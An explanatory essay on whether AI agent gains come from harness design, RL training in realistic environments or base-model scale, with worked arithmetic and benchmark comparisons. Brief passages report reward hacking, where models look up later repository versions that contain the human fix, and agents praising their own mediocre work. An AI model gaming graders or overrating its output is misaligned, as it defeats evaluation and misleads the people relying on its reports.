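# What will drive productivity gains from AI agents: pipeline design, training in real environments, or larger base models

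## The parts of an AI agent and the question of which one drives progress

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a spreadsheet. The programmer Willison (2025), in *2025*, defined an agent more simply as a language model that runs tools in a loop, and named coding and search as the two uses that had taken off.

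Agents have improved quickly, and the engineers and forecasters who work on them disagree about why. An agent's output depends on a large base model, the further training that shapes how the model acts, and the ordinary software that runs it. Some expect most future productivity gains to come from the further training and the software, while others think the size of the base model still determines how fast agents improve.

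### One bug, from request to fix

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, gives an example in its documentation of a programmer typing "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a file of login code. In the first turn, the model requests a run of the project's tests. The software around the model runs them and sends back the output, which shows three failures. The model then requests the file and its test file, and the software returns both. In the third turn, the model requests an edit and another test run, and all three tests pass. Its last reply is a sentence to the user with no tool request, so the loop ends.

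The model only produced text throughout, and the *harness* carried out every action on the computer. A harness is the software around a model that builds its context, gives it tools, handles errors and decides when to stop; many sources call it a "scaffold". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Before sending the request to the model, the harness adds instructions, a list of available tools and a note about the folder it is working in. After each tool call, it appends the result and queries the model again with the whole history. When the growing input nears the model's input limit, the harness replaces the history with a shorter summary.

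Small settings can determine whether an agent finishes a task. With a cap of two turns, the agent in Anthropic's example would have stopped after reading the files and before changing a line. On a benchmark, this would count as a failed task, even though the cause was the turn limit in a configuration file.

In *pretraining*, engineers train a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text and other data. The result is the *base model*, and *base-model scale* means the parameters, data and computing power that go into pretraining. The network learns what TypeScript looks like, what a login check usually does and what an error message tends to mean, but this knowledge alone doesn't make it fix bugs. Given a test log, a base model may well produce more test log, because that is a likely continuation.

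*Post-training* covers everything after pretraining. In part of it, the model learns to imitate good examples. In another part, *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model attempts tasks, receives scores, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, give fixing a bug as an example task. The *RL environment* is the setting, tools and rules the model works with. In this example, it includes an operating system and a copy of a code repository, saved when some tests fail. The *grader* scores the attempt, in this case with a program that runs those tests. One complete attempt is a *rollout*. The hope is that after many rollouts on many such tasks, the model will reliably follow habits like running the tests before and after an edit.

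*Reward hacking* is when an agent gets a high score from the grader without doing the task as intended. Barber and Denain's interviewees mention models that look up later versions of the repository, which already contain the human fix. Developers want *transfer*, which is improvement on tasks or tools that were not in the training environments, such as a company's private code.

The boundary between pretraining and post-training is less clear than these definitions suggest. To build its coding model Composer 2, the software company Cursor continued pretraining an existing model, Kimi K2.5, on data that was mostly code. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this stage as a way to supply a base model for the RL that followed. Barber and Denain report that labs also send material back to an earlier stage, by reusing successful rollouts as training examples in "midtraining", which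 comes between pretraining and post-training. Anyone who proposes to hold the base model fixed has to decide whether these stages count as part of it.

*Pipeline design* means designing the harness and the order in which models, tools, checks and people do the work. For the login bug, an engineer could have specified one model call to find the faulty file, another to draft a patch, then a test run and a human sign-off. In *end-to-end training*, the engineer would instead leave the order open and train the agent on whether the tests pass at the end, so that it learns the sequence itself. The two approaches are partly rivals, because engineers don't have to write the steps that an agent learns, though people often group them together as the alternative to bigger models. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey that treats an agent as a model plus a harness, Guo, Hao and colleagues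 (2026) expect agents to learn planning, tool use and error recovery through training, but they don't expect the harness to disappear.

### How the question arose

Until about 2023, progress in language models mostly meant progress in pretraining, so there was little to argue over. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that "effective compute" had grown about 22 billion-fold since 2014, with slightly under two-thirds of the scaling due to more physical computing and the rest to better pretraining methods. Post-training did exist, and *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) dates both imitation of examples and RL from human feedback to around 2022. It describes these two steps, together with pretraining, as the stable recipe for years.

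OpenAI trained o1, released in September 2024, with RL on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program can check. Every notable lab released a "reasoning" model of this kind in 2025. In a passage Willison quotes, Karpathy argues that RL gave so much capability per dollar that it absorbed computing power meant for pretraining. He attributes most of 2025's progress to much longer RL runs on models of similar size.

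Longer runs need more tasks, and to supply them, start-ups now sell copies of business applications and code repositories full of bugs. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. The term "harness engineering" appeared at about the same time. Osmani (2026), in *Agent Harness Engineering*, credits it to Viv Trivedy, while Guo and colleagues credit Hashimoto and OpenAI. Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, still calls pretraining the required foundation for everything else.

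### Scores, time horizons and saved labour

Arguments about what drives "progress" often slide between quantities that need not move together.

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that an agent completes. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) describes one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real issues from open-source Python projects and counts an issue as resolved when the agent's patch passes hidden tests. A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. It doesn't measure how long the agent runs or how much time anyone saves by using it. The evaluation group METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours in late 2025, compared with under 30 minutes for the best models of 2024.

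A *productivity gain* is more useful work per unit of human time or money. Suppose a programmer takes 60 minutes to fix a bug. An agent fixes half of all bugs, and she spends 20 minutes checking each attempt and fixes the rest herself. Her average is 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 50 minutes per bug. If a new harness attaches clear evidence to every patch and cuts checking to 10 minutes, the average falls to 40 minutes. She fixes 25% more bugs per hour, though the agent's score is still 50%. Suppose instead that a new model fixes 70% of bugs, but its sprawling patches take 35 minutes to check. Her average becomes 35 + 0.3 × 60 = 53 minutes, which is slower than the original 50 even though the agent's score rose by 20 points.

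### The thesis, and two weaker claims

The productivity claim worth testing is that, over a specified period, most of the growth in useful agent work would still have happened if base-model scale had stayed at its starting level.

Write $W(B,T,H)$ for the useful work an agent delivers per hour of human time, given base model $B$, post-training $T$ and harness $H$, and let 0 and 1 mark the start and end of the period. The thesis is true if

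$$\frac{\log W(B_0,T_1,H_1)-\log W(B_0,T_0,H_0)}{\log W(B_1,T_1,H_1)-\log W(B_0,T_0,H_0)}>\frac{1}{2}.$$

The test is to combine the old base model with the new training and the new harness. The thesis passes if this combination achieves more than half of the doublings in useful work that the full new agent achieved. For example, if the new agent increased useful work eightfold, which is three doublings, the thesis passes if the combination increases it fourfold and fails if the increase is only twofold.

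A lab can improve a base model without making it bigger by using better pretraining methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that improvements in these methods between 2014 and 2023 were equivalent to about 22,000 times more compute. If a test held scale fixed but let pretraining methods improve, the resulting gains would be wrongly attributed to environments and harnesses. So $B_0$ has to mean the old pretraining recipe as well as the old scale.

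It is much easier to show that harnesses matter today than to show that they drive progress. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites results from SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark, where six leading models scored within 4.9 percentage points of each other when they all ran in one standard harness. Moving Claude Opus 4.5 from that harness to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points. This is good evidence that a leaderboard can mislead, but it provides very little information about growth. If the best harness beat a plain one by ten points in 2024 and still does, and serious users had the best one all along, then harnesses contributed nothing to growth over that period.

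The claim that RL matters today is also weaker than the full thesis. Karpathy's account of 2025 comes close to it for that year, but the account is one practitioner's judgement about capability rather than useful work, and it describes what the labs did, not what would have happened on smaller networks. RL also depends on what the model can do before RL begins. If every attempt at a task fails, the scores are all the same and the model learns nothing from them, so several of Barber and Denain's interviewees want tasks that the model already solves a few percent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. Training could be indispensable and base-model scale could still determine how much it improves the model.

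### Why "mainly" is hard to define

Suppose useful work is the product of two factors, one for the base model and one for everything else, including training and harnesses, and each factor doubles. Output rises from 1 to 4, but there is no unique way to divide that gain of 3 between the factors. If the base model improves first, it raises output from 1 to 2, and the rest of the system then raises it from 2 to 4. If the order is reversed, so are the contributions. If only one factor had doubled, output would have reached only 2, so most of the gain would have been lost whichever factor stayed the same.

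In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), the geneticist Lewontin illustrates the point with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each has laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

This is why the test above counts doublings. In the example, each factor supplies one of the two doublings, whatever the order. If the test counted plain units, the thesis would be almost impossible to confirm, because once better base models alone double output, freezing them always removes more than half of the gain. Even if the other factor has grown a hundredfold, freezing the base models cuts the gain from 199 units to 99.

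Comparing doublings can settle which part drives progress only if the factors multiply, so that a given harness or training method yields the same factor on every base model. Research on pretraining gives reason to doubt this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured improvements in pretraining methods separately and then together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving in computing power, but the measured saving from the combination was 7.9-fold. Some gains also grew with scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, needed about 8 times less computing power than an older design to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

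Something similar could easily hold for agents. Suppose a new base model alone doubles output, while new training and a new harness together multiply output by 1.5 on the old base and by 3 on the new one. The total gain is sixfold. Training and the harness account for 23% of the doublings if the base is frozen, and 61% if they are added after the new base. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) handles this kind of problem with Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every possible order. Here, that average gives training and the harness 42%. The average is a reasonable convention, but the thesis is specifically about a frozen base, so the relevant figure is 23%.

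The same upgrades can also add less to a newer base model. If they multiply output by 3 on the old base and only 1.5 on the new one, the total gain is threefold and the frozen base achieves all of it, so the thesis passes with 100%. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether the gains from training and harnesses grow or shrink as base models improve.

Researchers often sidestep all this by splitting up the variation among existing agents. *Harness variance* is how much scores spread when only the harness changes, and *model variance* is how much they spread when only the model changes. Zhang and colleagues argue that harness variance is often as large as model variance or larger. Bulut, working from public SWE-bench Verified runs, found nearly the reverse. In the subset of 35 runs where models and harnesses recur in different combinations, the model accounted for 81% of the spread in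 ability, the harness for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. (With ten models and ten harnesses, the interval on that 81% runs from 54% to 93%.)

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to long tasks and to frontier models of comparable ability, so the choice of model can explain little of the variation in their results. Bulut's runs come from a leaderboard that spans October 2023 to September 2026, so the models probably differ more in ability. Lewontin warned that the share of variance assigned to each cause depends on the population sampled. Results are also harder to compare because *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares agents on medical tasks, counts the interaction between model and harness as part of the harness's share, while Bulut reports it separately.

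Even a model share of 81% would not be evidence against environment training. The "model" on a leaderboard is a base model plus all its post-training, so a large model share could come from pretraining, RL, or both. Separating their effects requires an experiment that varies one and holds the other fixed. Such experiments are uncommon even for the simpler split between model and harness, a question that *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes as "rarely answered directly".

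## The case for pipeline design

Engineers who favour pipeline design think that agents fail at long tasks mostly because of the harness, the software around the model. Osmani calls the difference between what today's models can do and what users see them do "largely a harness gap". He addresses failures without waiting for a better model. When an agent runs a destructive command, he adds a script that blocks it. When an agent gets lost in a 40-step task, he splits the job between a planner and an executor.

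At OpenAI, a team that grew from three engineers to seven spent five months building a software product with code written entirely by Codex. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, writes that early progress was slow "not because Codex was incapable, but because the environment was underspecified". The engineers' main job became finding out which tools or documentation Codex lacked and having Codex create them. The team estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken about ten times as long. They had no comparison group, and Lopopolo warns against expecting the same autonomy elsewhere without similar investment in tooling.

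A better comparison keeps the model fixed. Trivedy (2026) reports in *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* that the software company LangChain moved its coding agent from the top 30 to the top 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, by changing only the harness. Zhang and colleagues report that the agent's score rose from 52.8% to 66.5%.

### What the parts of a harness do

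A model keeps no memory between calls, so at each step it has only its training and the text that the harness sends. Models tend to reason worse as their input fills up, which Osmani calls "context rot". Codex summarises a long history when it nears the input limit, but the decline tends to start well before that, so some harnesses compress earlier. One harness that Zhang and colleagues built caps the input at about 32,000 tokens, summarises older steps, and uses keyword search to bring back the five most relevant ones. Osmani describes a simpler method for very long tool outputs, such as a 2,000-line log. The harness keeps the beginning and end in the input and saves the full log to a file that the agent can open.

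Compression can lose a detail that the agent needs later, and it doesn't solve every problem with long inputs. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began wrapping up its work early as it neared what it took to be its input limit, even when the harness summarised the history. Anthropic fixed this by starting a fresh agent with a written handoff note. Standing instructions also take up space. Lopopolo's team first put all its guidance in one large file, which crowded out the task and quickly went out of date. They replaced it with a file of roughly 100 lines that points to more detailed documents.

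The harness also determines which *tools* the model can call. Each tool's name, description and input format go into every request, so Osmani prefers ten focused tools to fifty overlapping ones. Zhang and colleagues cite the web-hosting company Vercel, where cutting an agent's tools from 15 to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. Adding tools can also help if they give the agent information it couldn't get before. Lopopolo's team connected Codex to a browser and to the product's logs so it could reproduce a bug on screen and check its own fix.

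Some failures, such as timeouts and dropped connections, have nothing to do with the model's choices. A harness can retry the failed call a few times, waiting longer each time. If the call still fails, the harness can send the model a short, structured description of the error instead of pages of raw output.

*Checking* catches mistakes after the model makes them. A harness can run the tests after every edit and report only the failures. Where no test exists, a second model can judge the work. Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own mediocre work, and that it was easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the working agent self-critical. In its harness, the two agents first agree on what "done" means for the next piece of work, and the evaluator then clicks through the running application as a user would. Anthropic compared this harness with a single agent on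 a request for a program for making video games. The single agent produced a program whose games didn't respond to input. The full harness produced one with a playable game, but cost more than 20 times as much to run. This was a single comparison, and the harness's developer judged the results.

*Rollback* restores an earlier saved state when a check shows that recent edits made things worse. Without it, the agent has to build on broken code, with an input full of failed attempts to repair it. The most complete harness in Zhang and colleagues' experiment keeps the last ten states and can go back up to three.

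A *subagent* is a separate run of a model that takes on part of the job, with a fresh history and usually a restricted set of tools, and returns a short report. This keeps the subagent's false starts out of the main agent's input. The drawback is that the main agent has to describe the subtask well, and the report may leave out something important.

Finally, *stopping rules* determine when a run ends. A cap on steps limits the cost of an agent that keeps repeating itself. Other rules keep agents from stopping too soon. In a "Ralph loop", for example, the harness intercepts the model's attempt to finish and resends the original request with a fresh history until the work meets a set goal.

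### Small error rates over many steps

These fixes can make a large difference on long tasks, even though each looks small, because errors accumulate. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and one failed step ruins the result. The agent finishes the task with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If each step succeeds 99.5% of the time, that probability rises to about 61%. A harness could achieve this improvement by catching half of the failed steps and having the agent redo them. This would double the length of task that the agent has an even chance of finishing, from 69 steps to 138.

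A better model can achieve the same half-point improvement by making half as many mistakes. The arithmetic explains why reliability matters on long tasks, but it isn't a reason to credit the harness over the model.

It does suggest that the value of a harness depends on the length of the task. With both the better model and the better harness, each step fails 0.25% of the time, and the agent finishes 78% of 100-step tasks. The harness therefore adds 24 percentage points to the weaker model and 17 to the better one. On a 400-step task, it instead adds 12 points to the weaker model and 23 to the better one. As models improve, harnesses could therefore seem less important to someone who always tests on the same benchmark and more important to someone who keeps moving to longer tasks.

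The steps in a real task aren't independent. An agent that misreads the request may get every later step wrong. But a failed step often does no lasting harm because the agent notices and repairs it, so an agent's ability to recover from errors may matter more than its error rate.

### The harness as a controller

Zhang and colleagues build their case on recovery. They borrow a distinction from control theory: an open-loop system acts without measuring the result, like a heater on a timer, and a closed-loop system uses the measurement to correct itself, like a heater with a thermostat. They treat the model as the open-loop part and the harness as the controller that closes the loop. In symbols,

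$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c(s_t)), \qquad s_{t+1} = C_H(s_t, a_t, o_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the full record at step $t$, and $c$ selects the part the model sees. The model $\pi_\theta$ produces an action $a_t$, the environment returns a result $o_t$, and the harness $C_H$ updates the record.

On this account, reliability on long tasks depends on the controller's stability, context drift and control lag. A run is stable if the agent's expected distance from the goal never grows from one step to the next. Context drift measures how far the model's input has moved from the original task. Control lag is the number of steps between the harness detecting an error and the model receiving a correction. Zhang and colleagues accept that a better model makes fewer errors, but argue that the response to an error depends on the harness and doesn't improve when the model does.

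The first half of this claim is hard to dispute, because a model can't react to a test result it never receives. The second half goes too far. In the login-bug example, the model itself requested the test rerun after its edit. A model that checks its work more often, or recognises a dead end sooner, recovers better inside the same harness. Models can be trained to do both, which is why some developers expect training to replace much of the hand-written workflow.

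The claim that Zhang and colleagues put to the test doesn't depend on the control theory. It is their "Binding Constraint Thesis", that harness variance often matches or exceeds model variance on long tasks among comparable frontier models. If $B(M,H)$ is the score of model $M$ in harness $H$, the total variance splits into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(B) = \mathrm{Var}_M\big[\mathbb{E}_H[B]\big] + \mathrm{Var}_H\big[\mathbb{E}_M[B]\big] + \mathrm{Var}(\text{model} \times \text{harness}).$$

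The first term measures how much the models differ in their average scores across all the harnesses. The second term does the same for harnesses, averaging across models. The last term is the remaining variation, which is large when particular models suit particular harnesses.

### Three models in three harnesses

The experiment tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 with three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each pairing of model and harness ran twice, with a limit of 50 steps per task. The minimal harness sent the model its whole history and raw error messages, and did not retry failed tool calls or run checks. The improved harness compressed the history, offered fewer tools, retried failed calls and returned structured errors. The full harness added a self-check at every step, detection of repeated actions, fuller validation of outputs, and rollback. The table gives the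 percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the two runs.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Gain, minimal to full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 8.5 |

The full harness scored 8.5 to 13 points higher than the minimal one, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by at most 5 points. The variance between harnesses averaged 18.48 squared percentage points over the three models, 7.8 times the variance between models, which averaged 2.37 over the three harnesses. The ratio was 8.7 in one run and 6.8 in the other. By the three-part formula, harnesses account for 88% of the variance in the table, particular pairings of harness and model for 9%, and models for 3%.

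In the logs, the model running in the minimal harness often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of something important in the growing history, or broke tests that had been passing. The improved harness seemed to keep the model more focused and led to smaller patches. The full harness caught edits that hadn't taken effect and test commands that had run no tests. Across the three models, it cost about 10% more than the minimal harness, though with GPT-5.4 it cost a third less.

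Zhang and colleagues also count six reversals, out of nine possible, in the ranking of two models. This finding is fragile because three of the six depend on a gap of half a point, which is one attempt out of 200.

One objection is that the researchers chose these three models because they had similar scores (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6) on a coding leaderboard.

To see how much this matters, suppose a fourth model scored 20 points below the average of the other three in every harness, giving it scores of 33.2, 38.0 and 43.2. The mean variance across harnesses would barely change, from 18.5 to 18.0, because the fourth model would gain as much from a better harness as the others do on average. But the mean variance across models would jump from 2.4 to 76.8, and the ratio of harness variance to model variance would fall from 7.8 to about 0.23. Models would then account for 81% of the total variance,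 which is coincidentally the share Bulut found on a leaderboard spanning three years. A gap of only nine points would bring the ratio down to about one.

The ratio also depends on the choice of harnesses. It would be about 3.3 without the minimal harness, which is deliberately bare. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that harness variance depends on which harnesses are sampled, and that there is no standard way to measure how different two harnesses are.

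They answer the objection about models by pointing out that they restricted the thesis to comparable frontier models from the start. They say that the 7.8 ratio isn't universal and that a much stronger model would perform better whatever the harness. This is a fair defence of the thesis as stated. A company choosing among the leading models of the same month is choosing among comparable models, and it may well gain more by improving its harness than by switching models.

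But the restricted thesis provides very little support for a claim about growth over years, because such a claim compares models from different years, and the thesis excludes those comparisons.

The simple model of accumulating errors can be used to estimate roughly how much better harnesses could have added to past growth. The full harness raised the average share of tasks solved from 53.2% to 63.2%. If errors occur at a constant rate per step, that means 27% fewer errors, and the agent could complete tasks about 38% longer with the same reliability. METR's time-horizon estimates for the best models rose about tenfold between 2024 and late 2025, which is more than three doublings. Even if every user had switched from the minimal harness to the full one during that time, the switch would account for less than half of one doubling. This estimate could be too low, because 91 of the 100 tasks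 would take a person less than an hour, and harnesses may help more on longer tasks.

### Automated harness search

Harnesses might improve faster if engineers didn't have to tune them by hand. In 2026, two groups had coding agents rewrite harnesses without changing the model inside them.

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, treat the design of a harness as a search for

$$H^* = \arg\max_H \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\,[\,r(\tau, x)\,],$$

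where $x$ is a task, $\tau$ is a rollout by the fixed model in harness $H$, and $r$ is the score. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reads the code, scores and complete logs of earlier candidates and writes new ones, which the system then tests. A typical run tries about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds and takes a few hours. The raw logs turned out to be essential. In a text-classification task, the median candidate reached 50.0% accuracy when the agent could read them, compared with 34.6% when it saw only code and scores. Adding written summaries in place of the logs gave 34.9%.

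On Terminal-Bench 2, the best harness the search found scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6. Terminus-KIRA, one of the hand-built harnesses the search started from, had scored 74.7%, so the gain was one or two tasks out of 89. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the search reached 37.6%, compared with 33.7% for Terminus-KIRA and 35.5% for the best earlier harness. Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89 tasks because they thought the benchmark was too small and expensive to split. They checked the winning code for leaked task details, but that can't rule out subtler fitting to those tasks.

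The other experiments used separate test data. The text-classification harness beat the best hand-designed one by 7.7 points on held-out examples while adding less than a quarter as much input. For olympiad mathematics, the search found a way to look up similar solved problems that raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which were not used in the search. A standard keyword search was only 1.3 points behind, so most of that gain came from looking up examples at all.

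In the same Terminal-Bench results, Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in the worst harness that Lee and colleagues list for it, while Haiku 4.5 scored 37.6% in its best. This limits Osmani's claim, a favourite among advocates of pipeline design, that a decent model in a great harness beats a great model in a bad one. The harness still mattered a good deal, since moving from the older Terminus 2 to Terminus-KIRA multiplied each model's score by about 1.19.

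*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a harness whose only tool is a command shell. In each round, GPT-5.4 attempts all 89 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks at least twice. One agent then studies the logs for the causes of failure, and another edits the harness. The editing agent must predict which tasks each change will fix and which it might break. The next round tests these predictions, and the system undoes changes that didn't work. Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the score from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for OpenAI's own Codex harness.

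This search also tuned and tested the harness on the same tasks, and it kept the best of its ten rounds, which favours a lucky round. When Lin and colleagues moved the finished harness to SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two more tasks out of 500, though the agent used 12% fewer tokens. The harness carried over much more convincingly to other companies' models, adding 5.1 to 10.1 points on the original tasks. About a third of the fixes that the editing agent predicted came true, roughly five times the rate for random guesses, but it foresaw only 11% of the tasks that its changes broke.

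### Which components help

Lin and colleagues started with a harness that gave GPT-5.4 only a shell, and the model scored 69.7%. It scored 62.9% in Terminus 2 and 47.2% in OpenCode, a full-featured coding harness, so a more elaborate harness can be worse than almost none.

Lin and colleagues also added each main part of the finished harness to the bare one on its own. A memory file of 12 lessons from earlier failures raised the score by 5.6 points, better tools by 3.3, and "middleware", which forced a final check before the agent could finish, by 2.2. The new written instructions lowered it by 2.3. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the complete harness gained only 7.3. On the 30 hardest tasks, the bare harness with only the memory file added scored 63.3%, while the complete harness scored 53.3%. Lin and colleagues explain that several parts prompted the same final check, so the agent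 wasted steps repeating it.

In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on ProgramBench, a benchmark of 200 tasks in which an agent must rebuild an existing program from scratch. They started from mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness built around the command line, and added one component at a time. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, for the components with the largest effects and for all of them together.

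| Added to the minimal harness | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All components | +7.37 | +6.21 |

Planning lists and written guides that the agent could load on demand brought smaller gains. Hu and colleagues found that subagents with general roles, such as "architecture design" or "test generation", lowered both models' scores. Subagents helped when they had roles suited to the task, such as studying how the original program behaves or comparing its output with the copy's.

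One reason for the gains is that the full harness changed how the agent explored the original program. When rebuilding jq, a tool for processing data files, the agent in the minimal harness ran the original 133 times and passed 25% of the tests. In the full harness it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. With the calendar program calcurse, the minimal harness led to too few runs instead of too many. The agent ran the original only three times before writing its own version, and passed 62% of the tests. In the full harness it ran the original 45 times and passed 75%.

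Compression probably hurt because the agent must remember many exact details over a long run to rebuild a program. It also cut the text sent to the models by 54% and 77%, so a user who cares about cost might accept the lower score. Zhang and colleagues' improved harness also compressed the history, and it outscored their minimal one. But it added better tools and retries too, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of compression. Most of their tasks were also short fixes, with fewer details to lose.

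Small models show a comparable pattern. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports ablations, which remove one part of the harness at a time, for models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. Removing tools or a file of lessons greatly lowered the smaller model's score, while removing most of the enforced checks made no clear difference. For the larger model, a running ledger of the work did not help without the lessons file, but the two together raised the score well above that of the bare model.

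An essay published by O'Reilly concludes that few systems need every component, and that builders shouldn't over-engineer what newer models may soon do unaided. Hu and colleagues' results support the first point. Their full harness, which had simple versions of only a few components, came within about two points of Claude Code and OpenCode with both models. This is encouraging for anyone building an agent on a small budget, but it weakens the case that harnesses will drive years of growth. If a few simple parts capture most of what the best commercial harnesses offer, further large gains on tasks like these will have to come from kinds of components that those products don't yet have.

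## The case for end-to-end training in realistic environments

In February 2025, OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and then writes a report with citations. Three weeks later, Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led the product, explained its design in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. Their explanation is also an argument against hand-designed pipelines.

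Before joining the project, Tobin built agents at a start-up using the method he saw most developers describe. An engineer draws a graph of operations in which some nodes are calls to a language model. The model can make a choice at a node, but the engineer fixes the order of the steps and the branches between them. Tobin found that this method produced a prototype quickly but failed in real use, because nobody could anticipate every situation the model would face.

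Suppose a pipeline for researching companies turns a question into five searches, summarises the top results and merges the summaries. On the third page it reads, the agent learns that the company changed its name in 2019. A human researcher would search again under the old name. The pipeline has no branch for this, so the agent merges five summaries that leave out most of the company's history.

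Tobin also thinks models make poor decisions at the nodes of such a graph because their developers trained them on tasks that only resemble those decisions. He expects much better results from optimising directly for the outcome than from combining models that nobody optimised for the whole task.

OpenAI therefore built Deep Research without a graph of predefined steps. It gave a version of its reasoning model o3 a browser and a Python tool and trained it with RL on hard browsing and reasoning tasks. According to OpenAI's launch statement, *Introducing deep research* (2025), this training taught the model to plan a search, backtrack and react to what it found. Fulford doubts that anyone could write an equally flexible script, because so much of research depends on what the last page contained.

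Both make exceptions. Fulford would still use a hand-written graph for a specific, predictable workflow. Tobin would use ordinary code, not the model, to enforce hard rules, such as never touching a certain database. A permission check works every time, while training only makes a behaviour more or less likely.

Fulford also said that a lot of the product's analytical ability came from the underlying o3 model. The launch scores don't show how much came from o3 and how much from the browsing training. Deep Research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and o1 scored 9.1%, but Deep Research had a browser and Python. The published comparison doesn't include o3 with the same tools but without the extra training. On GAIA, which tests web browsing and tool use, Deep Research scored 67.4% on its first attempt, less than four points above the previous best.

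However, o3 was itself the result of RL on top of a base model, so crediting o3 isn't the same as crediting base-model scale. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of gains. It adds that Anthropic, xAI and Google gained significantly from larger pretraining runs over the same period.

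### The training loop

In RL, the model attempts each task several times. The attempts differ because the model samples each token at random from a range of likely ones. A grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm compares the scores and adjusts the network's weights. The adjusted model then attempts more tasks.

Some of Deep Research's training tasks had a known correct answer, and others had a rubric, a list of criteria for a good report. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), another reasoning model graded each response against the answer or rubric.

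In a widely used family of algorithms, the comparison takes place within a group of rollouts at the same task. If rollout $i$ receives score $r_i$, and the group's scores have mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the rollout's normalised advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose an agent attempts the login bug eight times and the tests pass in two of the rollouts. With 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times 0.75}$, or about 0.43. Each passing rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The algorithm then changes the weights $\theta$ roughly in the direction

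$$\sum_i A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i),$$

where $y_i$ is everything the model wrote in rollout $i$. This makes the text of the two passing rollouts, including their tool requests, slightly more likely in future, and the text of the six failing ones slightly less likely.

The update gives every step in a rollout the same credit, so if a passing rollout opened an irrelevant file, that step is reinforced as much as the edit that fixed the bug. Over thousands of tasks, irrelevant steps appear about as often in failures as in passes, so their effects tend to cancel out. Rerunning the tests after an edit appears more often in passes, so the agent learns to do it more. An agent can therefore learn a sequence of steps that no engineer wrote. But learning this way is inefficient, especially on long tasks, where a single score covers hundreds of actions.

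If all eight rollouts fail or all eight pass, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the weights don't change.

### Which tasks teach a model something

A task's value for training depends on how often the current model solves it. Jiaxin Zhang (2026), in *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, measures the learning signal by the variance of a pass-or-fail score, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of a pass. The variance is highest when the model succeeds half the time and zero when it always fails or always succeeds.

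With normalised advantages, it also helps to know the chance that a group of $n$ rollouts contains at least one pass and one failure, which is $1-p^n-(1-p)^n$. The table shows it for two group sizes.

| Chance of solving the task | 8 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 25% | 90% | nearly 100% |
| 70% | 94% | nearly 100% |

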